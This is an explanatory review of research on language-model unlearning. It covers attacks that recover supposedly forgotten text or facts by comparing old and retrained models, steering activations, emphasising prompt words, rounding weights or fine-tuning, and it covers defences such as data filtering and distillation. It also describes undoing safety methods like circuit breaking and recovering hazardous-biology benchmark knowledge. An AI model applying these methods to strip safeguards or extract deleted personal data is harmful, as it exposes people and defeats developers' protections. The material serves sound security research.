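Guidance can hide text by subtracting the difference between the predictions of a model that saw it and one that didn't, or bring the text back by adding that difference. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) added the difference to recover data after exact unlearning, which researchers generally consider the safest kind.

In the attack scenario, a developer releases a model, receives a deletion request, and releases a second model retrained without the data in question. Someone who kept the first model now has both. The experiments repeated only the fine-tuning, starting from the same pretrained model and leaving out the forget set, which was 10% of the fine-tuning data. The attacker already knew the first half of each passage or, on TOFU, the question.

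The two models differ mainly in whether they trained on the forgotten text. Wu and colleagues reason that the old model's predictions lie partway between the retrained model's predictions and the text itself, so they start from the retrained model's prediction and move past the old model's. Suppose the old model gives Porto 45% and Lisbon 30% as the novelist's birthplace, and the retrained model gives Porto 60% and Lisbon 5%. The old model alone would answer Porto. But training on the biography made Lisbon six times as likely and Porto less likely, and exaggerating that change makes Lisbon the most likely answer.

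The table shows the percentage of passages for which each approach recovered the whole missing part:

| Data | Model | Retrained model alone | Old model alone | Comparison of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE news articles | Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| MUSE news articles | Llama 2 7B | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| TOFU invented authors | Phi-1.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| TOFU invented authors | Llama 2 7B | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
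| Biology papers from WMDP | Phi-1.5 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
| Biology papers from WMDP | Llama 2 7B | 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

(The biology papers come from WMDP's collection of ordinary research, which a model is supposed to keep, and not from its hazardous material.)

The retrained model had never seen these passages in fine-tuning and could complete almost none of them, so the text came from the old model. The retrained model provided a baseline of which words were likely anyway, and subtracting it left the words that the old model had learned from the forget set. On the news articles, this more than doubled the amount of text extracted from Phi-1.5, while the figure for Llama 2 rose only 5.4 percentage points from a much higher starting point. Wu and colleagues also found that the improvement shrank as the old model trained on the text for longer. The comparison has less to add when the old model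 can already recite a passage without it.

Exact unlearning did what its definition requires here, since the retrained model has no trace of the forget set. The recovered text came from the old model, and releasing the retrained model made that text easier to extract. In Wu and colleagues' example with 1,000 synthetic medical records, the old model alone reproduced 14% of the test records exactly, and comparing it with the retrained model raised this to 21%. A patient who asked for deletion could therefore end up more exposed to someone who had kept the old model.

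The researchers tried two defences. The first added unrelated material during retraining, so that the difference between the models would no longer reflect only the forgotten text. Extraction fell only slightly, even with ten times as much unrelated data as forgotten data. The second added random noise to each training update. Enough noise reduced extraction to roughly the level achieved using the old model alone, but the retrained model was then barely better on the retained data than a model with no fine-tuning.

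### Recovering facts that the target had kept

In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, one of the guiding models had learned the forgotten text, so it could have been the source of what was recovered. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) came closer to ruling out such a source in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, a study of approximate unlearning in several languages. They steered an unlearned model with a signal built from questions about other people.

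They translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on all the authors. They then trained the models to forget two of the authors, or 1%. The main unlearning method taught a model to prefer replies such as "I'm not sure" to the true answer. A separate language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, and its verdicts matched human judgments in 89% of a sample. For Qwen fine-tuned in English, the score on the forgotten authors fell from 93 to about 3 out of 100.

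Xiang and colleagues then made a second unlearned model from the fine-tuned one, this time unlearning a different group of authors. They asked both the fine-tuned model and the second unlearned model English questions about that group and recorded how the activations differed in each layer. They averaged these differences over the questions to get one direction per layer that represented the effect of unlearning. Finally, they asked the first unlearned model about the two authors it had unlearned and subtracted each layer's direction from that layer's activations as the model answered.

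This recovered 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. Random directions of the same size also produced gains in Qwen, perhaps because any large disturbance partly disrupts the learned "I don't know", but they were much smaller and less consistent.

The direction did not come from questions about the forgotten authors, so it had little opportunity to pick up facts about them. The fine-tuned model used to build it did know those facts, but the direction probably didn't carry them, because the researchers applied the same direction to every question. If it restores one author's full name in reply to one question and another author's genre in reply to a second, something else must determine which fact goes with which question, and the only other source is the unlearned model. Retention in the unlearned model is therefore a much better explanation than transfer from outside.

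Some of the recovered answers could still be guesses, since a model that stops saying "I don't know" will sometimes guess correctly. The recovery figures are also optimistic, because Xiang and colleagues chose the strength of the intervention by its results on the forget set, to estimate the most that an attacker could recover. Someone without the answers couldn't choose the strength this way. But tuning the strength can't put a specific name or book title into the direction, so it affects how many answers are recovered more than where they come from.

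Other evidence in the study suggests that the facts remained in the model. The unlearned model's activations stayed close to those of the fine-tuned model in the early and middle layers and diverged mainly in later ones. Xiang and colleagues caution that similar activations don't prove that a model is retrieving the same facts. Simpler evidence comes from a version of Qwen fine-tuned in all five languages. Unlearning in English lowered its English score on the forgotten authors by 88 points, from 95, but lowered its Chinese score by only 8, from 100.

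The direction built from English questions also worked in other languages, and best in Chinese, so unlearning seems to add a similar suppressing signal across languages. The researchers found similar recovery after gradient ascent and negative preference optimization, which don't teach a model to say "I don't know". They limit their conclusions to small forget sets of simple facts, which were added by fine-tuning shortly before unlearning. Knowledge from pretraining may respond differently.

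Unlike guided decoding, activation steering requires access to the target model's internals. It also acts earlier, on the activations from which the model computes its probabilities.

### Auditing a model by exaggerating its training

Auditors can use the difference between two models to find out what a developer taught one of them. Aranguri and McGrath (2025) did this with a method called model diff amplification. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as exaggerating the change from further training to expose rare harmful behaviour in the resulting model.

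Suppose training raises the probability of the first token of some bad response from 0.001% to 0.1%. An auditor who samples from the trained model would see the response begin about once in a thousand tries. Adding the difference between the trained and original models once more multiplies the token's probability by another hundred, to about 9% after rescaling, so the auditor would see the response begin about once in eleven tries.

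Brzozowski and colleagues used the same arithmetic to look for facts. Their method, contrastive decoding diffing, compares a fine-tuned model with the version before fine-tuning, using only their token probabilities. It starts from almost no text, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the topic.

They tested it on models that other researchers had fine-tuned on synthetic documents full of false claims. The tests covered five topics, including cake baking, the approval of a drug and Roman concrete, and four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each of the 20 model-topic pairs, a language model summarised 50 generated texts, and a grader scored the summary from 1 to 5. A score of 4 required at least two specific planted details, such as names or numbers, and a 5 required at least five. A summary that identified only the general topic scored no more than 2.

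The average score was at least 4 on 16 of the 20 pairs. A rival method that needs the models' internal activations averaged 2.42 and usually identified only the topic. The exaggeration mattered most for the largest model, Qwen3 32B, which averaged 1.82 when the researchers sampled from the fine-tuned model without subtracting the original.

These details must have come from the fine-tuned model, because the claims were false and came from documents that the version before fine-tuning had never seen. In the extraction after exact unlearning, the content also came from the model that had trained on it.

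The method also recovered an unintended detail of the training documents. An expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez appeared in the output for all five topics, as a baking researcher in one and a chemist in another. The language model that wrote the documents had invented her and kept reusing the name. For four topics, she appeared in about 25% to 56% of the documents and at broadly similar rates in the audit's output. For cake baking, she appeared in only 0.5% of the documents but 49% of the output. The comparison can therefore show that a model has learned something without showing how prominent it was in the training data.

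Brzozowski and colleagues tested planted facts rather than forgotten ones, so they knew what the models had trained on, which makes the method's failures informative too. Three of the four pairs that averaged below 4 involved Qwen3 32B, which scored no more than 2 on cake baking. With different settings, that model averaged 4.36 across the five topics. It had therefore retained most of the missing details, and an auditor who took the first result as proof of their absence would have been wrong.

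### Small guides that lack the forgotten facts

None of these studies steered a large unlearned model with small guides never trained on the forgotten facts. That test would be the closest counterpart to weak-to-strong jailbreaking, without uncertainty about whether the guides had been trained on those facts. TOFU would suit it well because researchers could leave the forgotten authors out of both guides' training data and train one guide to answer "I don't know" about other authors. Steering a retrained model with the same guides would show how many correct answers came from guessing.

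The outcome might depend on the unlearning method. If the target still gives Lisbon a higher probability than Porto but usually outputs "I don't know", guides with no information about the novelist can recover Lisbon by making that reply less likely. But gradient ascent lowers the probability of Lisbon. If it has left Lisbon at 1% and Porto at 60%, guides that give both cities equal probability multiply the target's probabilities for them by the same factor, so Porto remains far more likely.

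Xiang and colleagues found recovery after gradient ascent, which suggests that a target in this state could still encode the right answer in its earlier layers. Activation steering could reach it there, but small guides change only the final probabilities. If the guides failed to bring the fact back, unlearning might have removed it, or it might remain in layers they can't change.

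## Suppressed or removed: what recovery can and cannot prove

A recovered answer proves different things depending on whether the developer claimed that the model no longer gives that answer or that the model is indistinguishable from one that never trained on the data.

### Degrees of forgetting

It helps to separate four degrees, each harder to reach than the one above it:

| Degree of forgetting | How to test it | What may still be true of a model that passes |
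|---|---|---|
| Absent from normal output | Ask directly and take the most likely answer | The answer appears when someone rewords the question or draws a second sample |
| Absent under varied prompts and sampling | Reword, translate and approach the question indirectly, and draw many answers | The weights encode the fact, and a little training makes it usable again |
| No faster to relearn than for a model that never had it | Train both models on the same material and compare | Other traces remain, such as an oddly low probability for the forgotten text |
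| Equivalent to retraining without the data | Compare with models retrained from scratch | The model can infer some of the facts from the remaining data |

A fact is absent from a model's output if it appears no more often than it would from a model that never learned it, since any model sometimes guesses correctly. Training has suppressed the fact if it is absent from the normal output but the weights still encode it. Training has removed the fact only if recovering it is no easier than teaching it to a model that never learned it.

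Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal formally for a single fact. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. (It dates from 1948.) Imagine training a model and then unlearning this fact in two worlds that differ only in the right answer. If unlearning removed the fact, nobody could tell from the final weights which world they came from. With *Y* for the right answer, θ for the trained weights and *U* for the unlearning method, the condition is

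$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0$$

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A model that gives 1948 an extremely low probability fails this condition, because in the other world it would give that low probability to 1949.

The definition applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess. Computing the quantity exactly for a language model would require repeating its training in many such worlds, so researchers instead try to recover the fact and draw conclusions from the result.

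### The argument from a recovered answer

For a steered model, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The steered output contains the specific knowledge.
2. Neither the guides, the prompt nor chance supplied it.
3. So the target encoded it.
4. Training had aimed to remove it.
5. So training only suppressed it.

To establish that the output contains the knowledge, researchers have to check it against known facts and also ask questions with different right answers. A steered model that names Lisbon as the birthplace of every novelist will be right about the one born there without having recovered any knowledge.

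Excluding other sources is harder. The argument fails if one of the guides is a copy of the target saved before unlearning, as in the extraction of text after exact unlearning. The prompt can also be the source, for example when a question lists the possible answers. A correct answer can also come from chance, especially if researchers try several times. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random each time has a 68% chance of being right at least once in four attempts.

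The target may also infer the answer from related facts. If it retains the information that the novelist's family had lived in Lisbon for generations, it may infer her birthplace, and so might a model retrained without her biography. Comparing the target with one that was never trained on the fact controls for all of these other sources of a correct answer, and only the difference between the two models' results is evidence of retention.

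The argument usually fails for safety tuning because the training didn't aim to remove the capability. When weak-to-strong jailbreaking gets Llama 2 to answer, it overcomes the model's refusals, but this doesn't show that removal failed, since nobody attempted it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction and reports that later training undoes safety training used for unlearning far more easily than it undoes methods designed for unlearning.

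Even unlearning methods don't always aim to remove knowledge. One common approach pushes a model's activations on forget-set text towards a fixed random direction. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used a version of it to lower Zephyr 7B's score on WMDP from 54.4% to 25.6%, about the level of guessing, while its score on a general exam fell only from 58.4% to 55.9%. But the paper describes the random direction as noise that obscures the model's access to the knowledge. Deeb and Roger recommend that researchers state whether a method is meant to remove information or make it harder to reach.

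Partial recovery does not prove that training only suppressed the knowledge. If steering recovers half of the forgotten facts, training suppressed that half, but it may have removed the rest, or steering may have failed to recover them. The share of facts recovered, minus the share a model without that knowledge would get right, is therefore a minimum for the share the target model retained.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

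Deeb and Roger designed a test that rules out most other sources and needs no guide models. They split the forgotten facts at random into two groups, retrained the unlearned model on one group and tested it on the other. They chose facts that reveal little about one another, so learning the date of one event doesn't help with the date of another. The retraining can therefore undo a general tendency to withhold such facts without teaching the model the facts in the test.

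The researchers applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B: gradient ascent balanced by ordinary training on other text, scrambling the model's activations, and training on wrong answers. Three of the four sets of facts came from pretraining: the years of major 20th-century events, MMLU exam questions, and WMDP questions with overlapping ones removed. The researchers retrained on 628 questions and tested on 157. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, because a method should make a model forget facts, not just one way of phrasing them.

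The measure was the accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining, divided by the accuracy of the original model after the same retraining. For facts from pretraining, this ratio was at least 88% for all three methods, as long as unlearning had reduced accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Guessing inflates the ratio somewhat. If the original model scored 70%, a model that only guessed among four options would have a ratio of 36%. A ratio of 88% would then mean a score of about 62%, so the unlearned model would still have most of the knowledge after retraining, with about 81% of the original model's advantage over guessing.

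The result was different for the fourth set, random birth years for invented people, which the researchers had first taught the model by fine-tuning. The ratio stayed below 35% for gradient ascent and for training on wrong answers, though it was high for scrambled activations. A model that had never seen the birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model knew nearly all of them, its accuracy after either of the first two methods and retraining was hardly higher than that.

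Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. Models also learn TOFU's facts through fine-tuning, so success on this benchmark may overstate how well a method would remove knowledge learned in pretraining.

Yoon and colleagues found that retraining can recover forgotten knowledge even when the data doesn't concern the forgotten subject. They had a version of Llama 2 7B forget ten TOFU authors, then tested whether it could give an author's full name from details such as a date and place of birth. After 50 steps of gradient ascent to make the model forget, training it on questions about the full names of different authors brought names back within a few steps. Training it on other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, brought back none, even after many steps.

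These names very likely came from the unlearned model. The training that worked was about other people, and the training that included text with the forgotten authors' names failed. A model is also very unlikely to produce an invented full name exactly by chance.

Yoon and colleagues trace the effect to the form of the answers, which repeat phrases such as "The full name of the author is". Unlearning lowered the probability of these phrases more than that of the names, so retraining on other authors' names restored the phrases and, with them, the forgotten names. When the researchers reworded the forget-set questions in many ways and then ran 50 steps of unlearning, the same retraining no longer brought the names back. The average score on the retained authors also rose from 0.16 to 0.31. The rewording may have helped remove the names from the model, or only suppress them in a way that this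 kind of retraining can't undo.

Earlier work had concluded that training on text about a related topic restores the most unlearned knowledge, but Yoon and colleagues point out that it had compared unequal amounts of training. When they equalised the training, meaningless Latin filler text restored answers about Harry Potter about as well as descriptions of the character did. They measured recovery by word overlap with the original model's answers, so some of it may have been a return to the original style, but the filler text can't have taught the model anything about Harry Potter.

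### Recovering answers without changing the weights

Retraining produces a new model, so the results of these tests may not apply to the one the developer released. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, therefore tested unlearned models by changing only the prompt. They applied six unlearning methods to three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. When an unlearned model got a question wrong that the original had answered correctly, they added an instruction to concentrate on certain words in the question.

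| Forgotten material | Recovered by repeated sampling (%) | Recovered by emphasising words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 33.8 | 51.2 |
| Harry Potter books | 15.3 | 30.7 |
| Biosecurity questions from WMDP | 31.3 | 54.4 |

These are averages over the six unlearning methods, and the results varied widely. On the news articles, emphasis recovered 9.5% after one method and 83.3% after another.

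The news result is the most convincing of the three, because the questions ask for details that a model can hardly guess, such as the size of a pay rise for nurses. The WMDP result is weaker evidence, because a model can guess some of the answers, and the prompt revealed the answer if the emphasised words included part of the correct option. The search for the most influential words also relied on the original model, which an outsider may not have.

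Zhang and colleagues think that unlearning works by breaking the link between key words in the question and the right answer. On the news articles, the model relied on much the same words as before unlearning in 69.6% of the cases where it still remembered the answer, but in only 35.4% of those where it had forgotten. This doesn't show whether the change in words caused the forgetting or resulted from it, because a model that gives a different answer will tend to rely on different words anyway. The recovery is better evidence for their explanation, because emphasising the key words often brought the answer back.

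More unlearning made the facts harder to recover, but it also made the models more likely to give irrelevant or nonsensical replies. No method did well on both measures. Zhang and colleagues call this the dilemma of unlearning, because existing methods tend to either leave the facts recoverable or damage the model.

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, a benchmark by Qian, Zhang and colleagues (August 2026), adds indirect questions about facts a model should have forgotten. For example, a model that should have forgotten that Louis Joseph was a French citizen might still know on which continent he held citizenship. On Llama 3.1 8B, one unlearning method eliminated 59% of the model's accuracy on direct questions, but only 28% on a type of question that requires reasoning backwards. Forgotten answers were also often easier to recover for indirect questions than for direct ones. Some of these indirect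 answers may just be easier to guess, since there are, for example, far fewer continents than countries.

The benchmark's most informative recovery method is rounding the model's weights, which adds no information to the model. Developers often store weights at lower precision to save memory, which rounds each weight to one of a limited set of values. Unlearning methods that preserve a model's other abilities tend to change its weights very little, so the original and unlearned weights can round to the same values. In all three models tested, rounding recovered 78% to 87% of the forgotten answers to direct questions after unlearning with gradient ascent or negative preference optimization.

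Rounding the weights can't add a fact about Louis Joseph. Under Deeb and Roger's definition, processing the weights without outside information can never increase the information they contain about the answer. Lucky guesses might explain some of the recovered answers but are unlikely to explain most of them. For these two methods, recovery by rounding is therefore stronger evidence of suppression than any result from a guide pair, where the second model could have supplied the answer.

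Qian and colleagues included newer unlearning methods and found a trade-off similar to the earlier study's. On Llama 3.1 8B, a method that makes the model's predictions more uncertain at the start of an answer had a forgetting score of 93.0%, and no recovery method brought back more than 12.9%. But the model's score on reasoning tests fell by half. A method that scrambles activations preserved 99.2% of the reasoning score but left the facts easy to recover.

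The trade-off may be avoidable, since these results cover only current methods. In experiments by Yoon and colleagues, rewording the forget set both made relearning harder and reduced the damage to the rest of the model.

### Why erased knowledge survives

Researchers can't read individual facts off the weights of a large language model, but they can in very small networks. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) trained two-layer networks to recognise when a list of true-or-false variables satisfies at least one of several clauses, such as "variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true". After training, the pattern of weights in the first layer shows which variables belong to each clause.

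The researchers treated each clause as a piece of knowledge and made networks stop recognising one clause while still recognising the others. They did this with gradient ascent, task vectors and distillation. For the task vector, they trained a copy of the network further on the target clause and subtracted the resulting change from the original weights. For distillation, they trained a student network to imitate the original using only data without the target clause. They then trained each network further and counted the epochs (passes through the data) until it recognised the target at least 80% of the time.

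| Method | Change in the clause's weights (0 = none, 1 = unrelated) | Epochs to relearn from the target clause | From other clauses only | From all clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000–0.002 | 7 | 37 (54% of runs never did) | 9 |
| Task vector | 0.004–0.017 | 10 | 14 (17% never did) | 10 |
| Distillation | 0.989–1.013 | 17 | never | never |

Gradient ascent stopped the networks from recognising the clause but barely changed how they encoded it. Further training on the other clauses, with no examples of the target, restored recognition in nearly half the runs within the 60-epoch limit. After the task-vector method, the same training restored it in more than four-fifths. The distilled networks had a completely different encoding, and they learned the clause only when trained on it alone.

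Kodama and colleagues considered two explanations for the revival. The edit might be so shallow that almost any small change in the weights undoes it, or further training might push the weights back towards their original values because the target and the other clauses depend on some of the same features. To decide between these, they compared the direction in which erasure had moved the weights with the direction in which later training moved them. When that training used only other clauses, an average of 96% to 100% of the movement lay along the line of the original edit, whereas random movement would average about 42% for a clause with four variables. Random drift is therefore a poor explanation. The measure doesn't distinguish moving back from moving further away, but the weights had presumably moved back, because the networks recognised the clause again.

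A shallow edit may sometimes be the only kind that doesn't damage the rest of the network. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained small networks to compress 16 input features into four numbers and then reconstruct all 16. Features therefore have to share the four numbers. In the main experiments, the researchers made two features, A and B, shift the four numbers in opposite directions.

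Each network's score is how often it gave a higher B output to an input that contained B than to one that didn't, so 0.5 is chance. Deleting B's direction from the compressed numbers lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.50, but it more than doubled the error in reconstructing A, because A used the same line. Training only the output stage to keep B's output low also lowered the score to 0.50 and left A's error unchanged. The second method is better for keeping A, but it leaves B in the compressed numbers.

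It also left B easy to recover. The networks set negative outputs to zero, and training had pushed B's signal below zero. Restoring a single constant from a saved copy raised the average score over 100 networks from 0.505 to 0.815. One constant can't indicate which inputs contain B, so the networks must have kept that information.

Replacing negative values with their absolute values, instead of setting them to zero, increased B's output without recovering B. The output rose most for inputs that contained A and not B, and the score was 0.16, far worse than guessing. Someone who tested only inputs that contained B would have mistaken the increase for recovery.

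Samanta and colleagues imposed the opposite directions in these networks, but similar arrangements can also develop without being imposed. When the networks learned their own directions, A and B ended up nearly opposite in 5% of runs if the features occurred independently, and in 48% when the researchers did the most to keep them from occurring together. Nobody has shown that unlearning in language models follows the same pattern, but it could plausibly explain the trade-off between recoverable and destructive methods. If facts share space with abilities that the developer wants to keep, deep edits will damage those abilities and shallow ones will leave the facts in place.

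### When recovery fails

A successful recovery shows that at least one way of reaching the fact exists. Removal means that no way exists, and no experiment can try them all. Different methods often disagree about the same model, as these recovery rates for direct questions in the benchmark by Qian and colleagues show:

| Model and unlearning method | Repeated sampling (%) | Emphasised words (%) | Rounded weights (%) |
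|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, shifting attention away from key words | 90.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 32B, raising uncertainty early in the answer | 30.3 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 14B, negative preference optimization | 29.8 | 25.3 | 82.1 |

Repeated sampling recovered nine-tenths of the answers from the first model, probably because the right answers were still fairly likely without being the most likely. Anyone who had tested the model only by emphasising words or rounding its weights would have concluded that the answers were gone. A tester could have made the same mistake in the experiments by Yoon and colleagues, where training on other questions about the forgotten authors brought back no names, but training on different authors' names did.

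The small networks also show that information about B can remain after several tests fail to find it. In another experiment, Samanta and colleagues also let the compression stage change while they trained the network to suppress B. B's influence on the compressed numbers shrank to about a hundredth of its original size, and restoring the constant no longer helped. Most of the reduction came from training the other outputs, because B's signal interfered with them. A linear probe, a simple predictor trained on the compressed numbers, scored 0.51 for detecting B, almost the same as guessing. A more flexible predictor still scored 0.72, compared with 0.93 before suppression. That score fell to 0.50 when the researchers added a little random noise, so the remaining trace was real but fragile, and neither "suppressed" nor "removed" describes it well.

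A failed recovery is stronger evidence of removal if the method usually recovers hidden knowledge. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that unlearning removed a fact or hid it. If the method finds hidden facts 90% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that the fact remains to about 9%. If it finds them only 30% of the time, a failure lowers that probability to about 41%.

Deeb and Roger tested their method on a model they had trained to hide facts. They first taught it random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it was right 98% of the time. Then they trained only the second half to withhold some of the birthdays while still giving others. The layers that had learned the birthdays didn't change, so the facts had to still be in the model. Accuracy on the withheld birthdays dropped to 35%, and the usual retraining on some of them raised accuracy on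 the rest to 83%.

This result makes it somewhat more likely that ordinary gradient ascent had removed the birthdays, since the same kind of retraining recovered few of them afterward. But Deeb and Roger expect their test to fail if a model suppresses each fact in a different place, because undoing the suppression of one fact would then not restore the others.

### When suppression is enough

Deeb and Roger accept that safety may not require removal. As with UCD, suppression may be enough when people can reach the model only through text. The developer then aims to keep the answer from appearing under any prompt, however many samples are drawn.

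Showing that a model meets this standard is hard because nobody can try every prompt. Deeb and Roger note that researchers have overestimated how well models resist jailbreaks. Emphasising words and drawing more samples, which both work through text alone, recovered many supposedly forgotten answers. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights. Yoon and colleagues warn that harmless-looking training data could restore forgotten answers this way, so a developer offering such a service also needs to test for relearning.

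For models with public weights, how much work recovery takes also matters. A capable model can learn almost any facts with enough training on them, whether or not it once knew them. If recovery takes as much data and compute as teaching the facts to a model that never knew them, it is no evidence that the model retained them. The number of training steps means little by itself, and Deeb and Roger criticise earlier studies of relearning time for lacking a reliable baseline.

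The distilled networks in the study by Kodama and colleagues provide a rough baseline. They needed 17 epochs to learn the target clause from examples of it, while networks that had the clause erased needed 7 if it was erased by gradient ascent and 10 if it was erased with a task vector. The erased networks therefore had a considerable head start. But the distilled networks never learned the clause from a mixture of all the clauses, so relearning speed also depends on how easily a network can learn something new from its current weights.

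Slow relearning doesn't prove removal either, because some methods are designed to make a model harder to fine-tune. Deeb and Roger retrained a model protected in this way, trying a wide range of training settings, and it ended up as accurate on the test facts as the original model did.

The effort of recovering a capability through guided decoding includes making the guides, so if steering works only after someone has trained a guide on the missing facts, it is no evidence that the model retained them. A developer who keeps the facts out of pretraining altogether leaves an attacker nothing to recover, but can't stop someone with the weights from training the model on those facts.

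## Keeping knowledge out, and protecting models that have it

Developers can try to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model's weights, train the model to stay safe when someone steers it even though it has that knowledge, or restrict what outsiders can see and do. Keeping knowledge out is more useful when the knowledge is harder to put back. If a developer publishes the weights, only the first two protections remain.

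### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how hard it is to teach a model knowledge that its developers left out of pretraining. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on all the data and the others on versions without documents related to biological threats.

The filter used a list of key terms that a language model had drawn from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's collection on hazardous biology. A program kept the roughly 92% of documents that contained fewer than two of these terms. The strong version of the filter discarded the rest. In the weak version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones, which cut the share removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%. The classifier used less than 1%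 as much computation as training the model.

The researchers also had to fix the test, because a model could score 46% on WMDP's biology questions by always picking the longest answer, far above the 25% expected from guessing. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, the model rated each possible answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at about chance on this test, and the researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

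They then trained the filtered models on the hazardous-biology collection for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. One of those methods, circuit breaking, retrains a model to scramble its activations on harmful text. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking quickly, but left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged.

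O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps of retraining is not much in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think the bigger obstacle may be finding good training material. Building the WMDP datasets and questions, which are only a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous information, cost over $200,000. But nobody knows how the quality of the material affects the speed of recovery, so this obstacle is unconfirmed.

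The set-up also favoured the filter. The filter's key terms came from the same collection that the researchers used for retraining, and the test questions covered the same subject, so it targeted exactly what they measured. In practice, a developer has to predict before training which facts will turn out to be dangerous.

Removing whole documents also wastes a lot of useful text, because a harmless document may contain a few unwanted sentences. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), by Rathi and Radford, filters individual tokens instead. According to *DETER* (2026), a later study of filtering, this gives a better trade-off between removing unwanted knowledge and keeping the rest. It also tolerates labelling mistakes if the model gets enough pretraining, but works less well if filtering starts late. Rathi and Radford tested models with up to 1.8 billion parameters,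 and filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in the larger ones. That is encouraging because many safeguards weaken as models improve, but the largest current models are far bigger than those tested.

O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the discarded hazardous documents with false information, then added the results to the training data. This did little to suppress the hazardous knowledge and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even false biology helped them guess. *DETER* also examines whether the excluded data could make a model harder to retrain on the subject.

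Developers already filter the training data of some biological models. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without many viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that nobody had tested how well this safeguard resists tampering in such models. The study measures how much computation it takes to restore the lost ability in protein models of several sizes, trained with different amounts of filtering.

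### Distilling an unlearned model

Filtering pretraining data can't help a model that already exists unless the developer pretrains it again. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a method that takes less compute. They distilled unlearned models by training a student with random initial weights to reproduce the teacher's token probabilities. The student learned the teacher's behaviour without most of the knowledge that remained hidden in the teacher after unlearning.

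They began with an idealised case. They trained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They call the second model an oracle because it never saw the unwanted material, in this case Korean. They then trained two students to match the oracle's predictions on both languages, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both came to match the oracle almost perfectly. But when all three models were then trained on Korean, the student that started from the bilingual model's weights learned it much faster than the other student, which was about as slow as the oracle. The same thing happened with arithmetic, where the models were supposed to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

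This result also shows a limit of guided decoding as a test of whether knowledge has been removed. A steered model's probabilities depend only on the target's probabilities and the guide difference. If two targets give the same probabilities for every text, any guide pair will steer them to the same answers, even if one still encodes the knowledge and the other never had it. A short period of retraining distinguished the two students, which guided decoding could not have done.

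Developers who want to remove knowledge usually have no oracle to copy, so Lee and colleagues repeated the distillation with ordinary unlearned models as teachers. They used three unlearning methods: gradient ascent balanced by training on the retained data, making the model's predictions on the unwanted material as uncertain as possible, and scrambling the model's activations. With each method, a fresh student relearned the material more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained only on filtered data.

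The student's robustness depends on how well the teacher has unlearned. In the arithmetic experiment, scrambling left 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division and only 62% on addition and subtraction. The uncertainty method left 1.3% and 80%, and its student was more robust. This is expected, because a student copies the teacher's probabilities, including any slight bias toward right answers that remains after unlearning. Guided decoding could also amplify such a bias, so distillation protects less against steering if the teacher's output still contains it.

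Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it. They mix its weights θ with random numbers *N*:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-s)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + s\,b\,N$$

Here *s* sets how much of the old weights to replace, and *b* sets the size of the noise. The weights don't change when *s* is 0, and the model starts again from random weights when both are 1. The damaged model then learns from the undamaged one until it has recovered at least 95% of its performance on the retained material or has gone through the training data once. More damage made the unwanted skill harder to relearn but took more computation to repair. At its strongest, the method matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the computation, and it needed labels marking data as wanted or unwanted for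 only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

Needing fewer labels may matter less than it seems, because O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data cheaply. The main advantage is that a developer can apply the method to a model it has already trained. Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones to cut running costs, so unlearning the large model first would add little expense for them.

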